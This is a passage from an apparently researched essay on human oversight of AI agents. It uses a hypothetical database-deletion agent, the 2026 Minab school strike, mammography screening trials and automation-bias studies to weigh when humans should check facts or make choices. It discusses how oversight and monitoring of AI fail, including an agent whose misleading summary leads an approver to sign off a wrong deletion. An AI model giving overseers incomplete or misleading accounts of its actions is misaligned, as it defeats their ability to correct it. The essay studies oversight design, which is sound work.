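|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Approval from the agent's summary | 8.3 hours | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Independent check of the logs | 83 hours | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 30-day recovery period, no approver | None | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Approval from the summary puts a human signature on every deletion and prevents two errors, whereas the recovery period reverses 18 without any signatures. If deletion is permanent, though, the recovery period can't help, and the independent check is by far the best of the three. The same would be true for an agent that sends emails or publishes files, because the company can't make people forget what they have read.

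Even when the company can restore a database, people may have to work without it for a while. The recovery period leaves two permanent losses and 18 temporary ones, and the independent check leaves four permanent losses. The recovery period is better only if a temporary loss does less than a ninth as much harm as a permanent one.

The average also doesn't show which errors remain. People quickly notice the loss of a database they use every day, but the finance team opens its records once a year and probably wouldn't notice within 30 days that they were gone. The finance database could easily be one of the two that the recovery period fails to save. The company might therefore keep the recovery period for everything and have the engineer check only the databases that people are likely to use once or twice a year.

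### The cost of reviewing

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes it in a rule for deciding when a person should check a value that software has read from a document. Review is worthwhile when the expected loss without it is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected loss from remaining errors.

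For the databases, ignoring wrong refusals, this rule favours approval from the summary over no review if a wrong deletion is worse than losing about four hours of an engineer's time. The independent check prevents 14 more errors than approval from the summary but takes 75 more hours, or about five and a half hours per additional error prevented. It is worth the extra time if losing a database is worse than losing those five and a half hours, as losing the finance records surely would be.

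Wrong refusals matter more as the agent improves. Suppose the engineer making the independent check also blocks 5% of the good deletions, or 49 databases. The check prevents 16 errors, so leaving review time aside, it is worthwhile if an error does at least about three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If the agent's error rate falls to two in 1,000, the check prevents only 1.6 errors but still blocks about 50 good deletions, so an error must do about 31 times as much harm for the check to be worthwhile. An error may well be that much worse with old databases, where a wrong refusal wastes some storage. This is less likely for the agent guarding a network, where a wrong refusal can leave an intruder inside.

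The company can't fix this just by telling the engineer to be more suspicious, because that tends to raise both *d* and *f*. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat oversight as a signal detection problem in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, which is a standard way to analyse this trade-off. Better evidence can improve one rate without worsening the other.

The formula also treats each action as separate, although one error can lead to others. After deleting the finance database, the agent might find that a reporting program no longer connects to anything and delete that too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a model, not based on measured data, in which the harm from each unreviewed action rises as the agent does more without review. In one example, the model's solution is to review about a fifth of the actions because errors can spread. Comparing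 only the initial harm with the cost of a review would suggest reviewing none, since the harm starts at a third of that cost.

### What counts as evidence

Any such calculation depends on the detection rate, which companies may simply assume. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to a human by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Of the 496 policies tested, 311 then sent every case to a human, which amounts to not using the agent.

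The best way to measure the effect of a reserved function is to compare the same work with and without it, using errors the researchers already know about. The database company could copy 20 databases that it knows people use, mix the copies into the agent's list, and count how many are deleted with and without an approver. It would also have to count the correct deletions that the approver blocks. Airports already do part of this with *threat image projection*, which adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and records whether the screener notices. EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people alert, but it also measures detection during real work. However, planted errors can give misleading results if they are easier to spot than the errors the system makes.

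Real decisions are harder to score because a refusal can hide what would have happened. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the *selective labels problem*, and they dealt with it by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. This let them estimate the difference in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with the algorithm, though they couldn't determine either rate. They found no significant improvement from the recommendations. The algorithm decided no cases alone in the trial, so they could only calculate a range of possible differences between its error rate and the judge's. The database company can check a refusal more easily, by keeping a database that the engineer refused to delete and seeing whether anyone opens it over the next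 year.

Checklists are cheaper than experiments but provide much weaker evidence that oversight works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how auditors might test the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, while an experiment could show whether those staff notice errors and correctly override them. Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that experiments need expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that companies may have to repeat the experiments when the software or staff change.

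According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Those studies can show that people miss a certain kind of error under certain conditions, but a company should be cautious about using their detection rates in its own calculations.

Individual stories of success and failure provide even less evidence of whether human control prevents harm. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and point out that one successful run is weak evidence about rare failures. Accident reports have a similar weakness. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The investigation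 showed that human monitoring had failed and that Uber's system had not done enough to keep the driver attentive, but it could not show how often other safety drivers had prevented a collision. To learn that, investigators would need a record of every time a driver braked for something the car had missed or braked unnecessarily.

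## Reserving perception

The engineer who approves the deletion of the finance database chooses sensibly from a false description of it. Errors like this are the main reason to reserve perception, rather than only the final decision, for a human. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice can be no better than the facts it rests on.
2. A reviewer who sees only the machine's account of the facts cannot find the errors in it.
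3. So a human should establish the facts, or check them independently.

Both premises are a little too strong. A cautious choice, if one is available, can make up for a mistake about the facts, as when the engineer archives a doubtful database instead of deleting it. A commander has no equivalent to archiving, but may be able to wait for newer evidence. The first premise is most convincing when the action is permanent and the right choice depends on a single fact, such as whether the building is a school.

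The second premise does not always hold, because a machine's account can contain clues to its errors, such as the dates its logs cover. It holds for errors that leave no trace in the account. These are often omissions, and only an independent check can catch them.

Even with these corrections, the conclusion follows only if a person who looks at the evidence will read it more accurately than the machine, or at least make different mistakes. The premises don't establish this, or that a human has to do the check.

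### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Airwars has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. The county prosecutor announced 156 deaths in April, down from an earlier figure of 168, and included a six-month-old fetus in the total. A letter from 25 US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in all. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults.

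The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is running the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A general from outside CENTCOM investigated and submitted findings in April. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to the defense secretary had told staff to expect no publication before the November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on the partisan site Crust News. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials, and the findings could change it.

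The error began with how the military stored information. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security, a journal of national security law, describes those buildings as a lawful target. The US target database listed the school as part of the naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, traces the entry to a system called MIDB. The military built MIDB in the 1980s, and people still update much of it by hand. An automated replacement is years behind schedule.

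In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and appeared to be a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the site several times over the following years without updating the entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

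People also miss evidence that is available to them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who say that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite pictures. Public sources also mentioned the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer who saw only the database entry and an old photograph would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

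The commanders had reason to doubt the intelligence. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources say the commanders did this for "expediency", in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated requests to verify the intelligence again.

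Two other safeguards were weak. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone began it for this site. NPR and ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian casualties by about 90% in a year. These teams verified targeting data and kept lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The cuts would have reduced the chance of finding the error, but no published evidence shows that they are why it was missed.

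The role of AI is disputed. The military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest and rank targets. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly also used Anthropic's Claude model, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, the model had played, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026).

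Albergotti's sources say the compound probably came from a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg's report and this account could both be right. If people listed a school as a naval building, software that ranks the list may well recommend it.

By all accounts, a human made the final choice. Cooper said in March that people always decide "what to strike, what not to strike, and when to strike" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision at Minab. The case is unpublished, but his belief fits the stated policy. The reports describe no fault in execution, since the missiles hit a site on the target list.

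Cohen's sources say that after the strike, the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week and found that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes.

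The case supports the first premise of the argument, because the strike could not be undone and everything depended on what the building was. It gives less support to the idea that a human should establish the facts, because humans had done so. One analyst got them right seven years before the strike, but the military's systems did not pass the finding on to the people who needed it. A rule that only assigned perception to humans would therefore have changed little.

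Similar mistakes happened before the military used AI on this scale. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes a 2015 US strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility and a 2021 US strike that killed ten Afghan civilians after a misidentification.

A rule requiring an independent check would have been more likely to prevent the strike. A recent satellite photograph or an internet search, neither of which depended on the old entry, could have shown that the building was a school. The rule would also have needed to block the strike until somebody made the check, since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had.

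### Who reads a mammogram

Minab is one case, known from partial accounts. Breast screening gives much better evidence on who should do the perceiving, because researchers can change who reads the X-rays and count the cancers found. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive, and several large studies have tested whether software can take over part of the reading.

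The best known is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and any areas the software had marked as suspicious. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the number of readings.

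Two other studies used different designs. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023) had two radiologists and an AI system assess the same examinations, then compared the results of different combinations of the three. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025) followed German radiologists who could choose whether to use AI for each examination.

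| Study | Women | Arrangement with AI | Cancers found with AI | Cancers found by two radiologists without AI | Human reading work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernström and colleagues (randomised) | About 106,000 | Software decides whether one or two radiologists read | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 44% fewer readings |
| Dembrower and colleagues (same women, several readers) | 55,581 | One radiologist and software | 261 | 250 | One reading per woman instead of two |
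| Eisemann and colleagues (observational) | 463,094 | Two radiologists, at least one using software | 6.7 per 1,000 | 5.7 per 1,000 | Still two readers |

The number of cancers found can overstate the benefit of screening, because some would never have caused illness. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, since these include tumours that the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show, as it was designed to, that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared 98.5%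 of healthy women in both.

These results count against giving humans as much of the perception as possible. The Swedish trial removed nearly half of the human readings and found more cancers. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software decided which ones needed a second reading. The trial therefore supports letting a machine direct human attention, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody looked at the low-risk images.

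The study by Dembrower and colleagues comes closer to answering that. The software alone would have led to 246 cancer diagnoses, against 250 for two radiologists, so it was about as good as a pair of specialists at this task. One radiologist and the software did better than either, with 261, and two radiologists and the software reached 269, probably because the software and the radiologists missed different cancers. If so, a human reader remains useful even when the machine is just as accurate.

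Screening also has advantages that most agents' work lacks. Radiologists see the image itself, not a summary, the task stays much the same from one woman to the next, and later diagnoses reveal many of the errors. A company's engineer and its database agent may not complement each other as well.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

A radiologist who sees the software's opinion before forming their own may no longer give an independent reading. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each image had a suggestion beside it, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

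When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct on only 20% of the mammograms, the moderately experienced on 25%, and even the very experienced on only 46%. The experiment used few images and many more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so its results are a poor guide to how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice because of this effect. But the radiologists all had the image in front of them, so the experiment does show that giving someone the raw evidence is not enough to make their check independent.

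An obvious remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this with showing the AI's answer from the start, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays of animals. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not make them spend longer on the task.

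Answering first therefore keeps the person's reading separate, but it doesn't ensure that they combine the two readings well. One solution is to leave the person's first judgment alone and alert them only to serious disagreements. The German system did this with a feature its developers call a *safety net*. If a radiologist marked an examination as unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert highlighted the area in question and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues report that these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

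The same system also labelled many examinations as normal before the radiologist read them, which could encourage radiologists to look less closely. The study can't separate the effects of the two features, and radiologists chose when to use the system, so the 204 diagnoses don't measure the effect of answering first. They do show that a machine can catch human errors without giving its assessment of every case beforehand.

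People may also have information that the machine lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not consistently do so, even though they were accurate enough to have helped.

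Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own view. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist work with the AI's help.

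This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which people followed a machine too readily. But the studies used different tasks and presented the advice differently. A reader can easily copy a category printed beside an image, but has to weigh a probability against their own estimate. The studies make it hard to predict whether a reviewer will trust a machine too much or too little, so a company would have to test its own arrangement.

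They also suggest that the company could ask an engineer who knows the finance team's habits which teams might need a database, and when, before showing the engineer the agent's conclusion. The engineer might then remember the annual accounts, whereas a summary that already called the database unused would give no reason to think about them.

### Too much to look at

The most practical objection to reserving perception is that people cannot look at everything. An agent may read thousands of log entries to produce one recommendation, and a military sensor network collects far more imagery than analysts can view. If people had to establish every fact, an organization would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

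This objection applies much more to gathering all the evidence by hand than to checking the facts on which an action depends. The engineer does not need to reread every log to ask whether anyone uses one database each spring. CENTCOM carried out about 500 strikes a day in the first 11 days of the war. If we assume that checking each target against recent imagery takes an hour, the work would require about 63 analysts on eight-hour shifts. That is a large but not impossible team for the US military, though finding enough trained people might be harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people to do it in 2017.

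Another objection is that machines often perceive better than people, so a human check could make things worse. The screening studies give this some support, but the answer depends on the task. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers in one US Army unit correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Those figures are old for AI and may no longer hold. Accuracy at recognising objects would also not have been enough at Minab, because a system could identify a building perfectly in a seven-year-old photograph and still be wrong about what it was in 2026.

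If the difficulty is the volume of data, a second machine could do the checking. For example, an automated comparison with a public map could flag a supposed naval building that the map shows as a school. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the Minab error, because it can take in much more information than the existing human-led process. That is plausible for a system told to search public sources, but nobody has published a test on the Minab data.

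CENTCOM reportedly chose this approach after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

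The changes address the failure at Minab more directly than another human signature would. But Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, and unless a person does, the same wrong entry may turn up in a later plan. Commanders also reportedly bypassed warnings in February, and better detection doesn't help if they can bypass Maven's flags too. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not remove targets by itself, so the same people who were in a hurry last time would still decide how to respond to a flag.

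Maven also takes part in the process it is checking, but the check's value depends mainly on the evidence it uses. Even a separate program would repeat the old mistake if it read the old database, while Maven can find the mistake if it consults a recent photograph. Using a different system helps when the error lies in interpreting the evidence, as it did with the AI reviewers described earlier.

The database company could combine a machine check with a human one. Suppose, as before, that its agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 20 are wrong. A second program compares each proposal with sources the agent did not use, such as backup records, invoices and the calendar of yearly tasks. If it flags 80% of the wrong deletions and 5% of the right ones, the engineer would have 65 cases to examine, 16 of them real errors. At five minutes each, this would take about five and a half hours, compared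 with 83 hours for checking every deletion. If the engineer judged all 65 correctly, four errors would remain, the same number as after the full manual check.

These figures are invented, and they depend on the second program having sources that could reveal what the agent missed. Somebody who knows how the company works has to choose those sources. The engineer could also check a random sample of the unflagged deletions against older logs to find what both programs are missing.

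## Reserving choice

Suppose the database company's checks work, and the engineer learns that the finance team opens its records every spring. Whether to keep the database running, archive it or delete it still depends on values as well as facts. If a wrong deletion does 50 times as much harm as needlessly keeping an old database, the company should delete only when the chance that someone needs the data is below about 2%. An agent can calculate that threshold, but a person has to judge how much worse a wrong deletion would be.

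But a person can supply that number once, before the agent starts work. The company needs another reason to have a human make every choice. The best-known reason in human-factors research is that people cope better with a machine's failure if they have kept selecting the actions themselves.

### How choosing could keep people aware

The proposed explanation is situation awareness. To choose between actions, a person has to find out what state the system is in and predict what each action would do. If the machine then breaks down, the person already knows much of what they need to take over. Someone who only watches a machine choose can skip this work, and may have to start it during an emergency. Similarly, in memory experiments, people remember words better when they produce them than when they just read them.

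If the database agent crashes halfway through a clean-up, an engineer who chose what to do with each database will have some idea of which ones matter and what remains to be done. An engineer who left those choices to the agent will have to work this out from its records.

Researchers predict that a higher degree of automation will improve work while the machine functions and make it worse when the machine fails. They call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder.

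An experiment with pilots gives some support for reserving choice for humans. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and in one condition the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving weapon release to them. But faster responses on a monitoring task don't show that pilots would hold fire when the computer had identified the wrong target.

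### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. Few of these experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers instead ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people performed with them. They treated two systems as tied if the difference in performance was not statistically significant.

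They compared the two rankings using *Kendall's tau*, a number from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment tests three systems, and people cope with a failure best on the least automated and worst on the most automated. The rankings are exactly opposite, so tau is −1. If people cope equally well on the two more automated systems, tau is about −.82. A positive tau means more automation came with better results.

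| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau, all experiments | Average tau, experiments that automated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | +.68 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.34 | −.90 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Not reported |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but tau measures how consistently results rise or fall, not by how much. An experiment in which people reacted two seconds late and one in which they crashed a simulated aircraft could both score −1. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, but was unaffected in four and rose in two.

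"Failed" here means that the automation broke down completely and people had to do its task by hand. With AI agents, the more common worry is instead that people won't notice when a working machine recommends the wrong action. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, for which the overall pattern was weaker.

The last column of the table is the best evidence for reserving choice in particular. It covers six experiments that compared systems that only helped people understand a situation with systems that also selected or carried out an action. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation crosses a *critical boundary* between information analysis and action selection. They recommend keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to take over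 by hand is a serious concern.

The −.90 is probably weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments. In the published table of results, only Manzey and colleagues (2012) and Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) seem to have measured performance after a failure. Their values, −.816 and −1, average to −.91. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

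The two experiments also gave conflicting evidence about the explanation. Situation awareness fell with more automation in the 2012 experiment (τ = −.707) but didn't change in the 2011 one, even though performance after the failure still got worse. The boundary may be real, but the evidence for it is two laboratory experiments from one team, and only one of them supports the idea that making the choice helps people by keeping them aware of the situation.

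### The nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation predict much in complex jobs. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures manually and with software at three degrees of automation. As the software did more, the crews' situation awareness rose, and they handled faults no worse.

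*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also describes a simulation with much more automation, in which the system took a plant from a cold start to half power and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings and found 17 probable cases of operators losing track of what was happening. They had experts examine each one, but did not find the drop in performance that the theory predicts.

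Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They point out that a valve in the plant failed in the main experiment, but the procedure software never did. Working software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people lose the machine's help.

They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, a questionnaire about which plant measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect on performance, and it didn't measure routine performance. The operators did report more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the theory, and Wickens and colleagues think their critics gave these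 ratings too little weight.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) answers the point about the valve. It argues that researchers have often defined automation failure too narrowly, and uses three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. The loss of the finance database would be another example, since nothing broke down and nobody had to take over.

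The objections are good enough that the nuclear experiment can't rule out the lumberjack effect. But even without that experiment, the relevance of the original evidence to complex real work is still an open question, as Wickens and colleagues accept. Most of that evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Generative AI adds to the uncertainty because it can automate all four functions at once for people with no training, and *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the older findings apply to these users.

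Even if the effect is real, it matters much more for some agents than for others. When the database agent breaks down, the company can leave the remaining databases alone until someone fixes the agent. If an agent defending a network breaks down during an attack, a human may need to take over at once, so the case is stronger for having people practise making the choices it normally makes.

### Does a human with AI advice choose better?

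Most errors happen without a breakdown. When the agent recommends and the human chooses, the important question is whether the two together choose better than either would alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. On average, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Combining them helped when the human alone was better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better.

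The same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears. By October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

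These two results are compatible. If a doctor alone makes the right diagnosis 70% of the time, an AI alone 80%, and the doctor with the AI 76%, the doctor is more accurate with the AI's help but still less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that compared only doctors with and without AI would call this a success.

The results vary a lot around these averages, and only 171 of the 1,955 compare the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone, because few experiments tested the AI alone. That comparison also sets a demanding standard, since a company may not know in advance whether its engineer or its agent is better. The experiments mix measures such as accuracy, speed and creative quality. A person who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent one disastrous choice, but a pooled score would not show this.

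In the 2026 analysis, people and AI achieved more together when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This suggests giving each a different job rather than having a person repeat the AI's decision. However, the experiments it compared also differed in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

The other concerns feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in most of them, participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better when participants learned how their decisions turned out, though the evidence is tentative. The database company could tell its engineer each month which deletions people had asked to reverse. The engineer might then notice that the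 agent tends to be wrong about databases that people use once a year.

Feedback won't help much if the human and the machine make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. The problem is extreme when an engineer reads only the agent's summary.

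### Which choices to automate

A company could automate some cases, leave others to people, and have people decide the rest with AI advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for sorting cases this way and tested it on fact-checking.

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could look things up online. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true.

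Because the AI is calibrated, it is easy to calculate how accurate it would be alone. When it gives statements a 90% chance of being true, answering "true" will be right 90% of the time. At 50%, either answer will be right half the time. To measure how often people are right when they see each probability, the researchers had 1,501 participants judge 30 statements each.

When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on the AI's. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people who had seen that number did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. The researchers tested this policy and several alternatives on a new group of participants.

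| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Both mixed policies beat the AI alone because people and the AI decided different cases. Showing people the AI's probability on their cases made no significant difference, which isn't surprising, because a probability near 50% contains little information. When people made every decision, the AI's advice did help, and a signal with three settings worked as well as an exact probability.

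Participants did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own research too much. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting participants' distrust of the AI by only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study also distrusted the AI, but they didn't overrate their own judgment. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

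In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used their measurements of people to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a much better model than GPT-4o. Alone, the newer model was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still give people about 14% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers did not test these predictions in a new experiment, and they assumed that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The newer model may also be more accurate than its score suggests, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked.

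For tasks like fact-checking, reserving every choice for a person now makes the results worse, which is a serious argument against a general rule that humans must decide. But fact-checking has two features that many agent tasks lack.

The AI's probabilities were calibrated using thousands of statements with known answers. A company can calibrate its agent this way only if it later learns which of the agent's judgments were right, and the finance team's yearly visit might be months away.

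The other is that every mistake counted the same. Suppose the agent gives a 97% probability that the finance database is unused. Under the experiment's cut-offs, the agent would delete it without asking anyone. But if wrongly deleting the database is 50 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the agent needs to be more than 98% sure, so it should leave the database alone or ask. The method can account for this if the designer specifies how bad each mistake is. A company that sorts cases by confidence alone will automate the choices where the agent is confidently wrong, including any that do permanent damage.

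### Following advice and overriding it

Someone who gets to choose may still give the machine's advice too much or too little weight. The better-known error is giving it too much weight, called automation bias. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, cites a review by Goddard and others which found that both experts and novices are prone to this bias, novices more so. It also cites an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people followed AI advice that contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. Warning people about possible errors may help. In a study by Kupfer and others of hiring decisions, people who knew that the system could be wrong reviewed its recommendations more thoroughly and decided better.

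Clinical alerts show the opposite error. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override many of the warnings. They may be ignoring good advice, or much of the advice may be useless.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether a doctor is overriding the right warnings. Suppose software issues 200 warnings, of which ten would prevent serious harm, and a doctor overrides 180 of them. If the 20 warnings the doctor heeds include all ten important ones, the doctor has used the system well. If they include only one, nine patients are at risk. The override rate is 90% in both cases. Similarly, a company can't judge how well its engineer is choosing by the share of recommendations the engineer accepts, because it needs to know which ones should have been rejected.

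In this invented example, only one warning in 20 matters, so a doctor who dismisses one without thinking is usually right and learns to do it again. This may be why people stop reading alerts. A hospital could show only the more serious warnings, but it would then miss some of the less obvious dangers.

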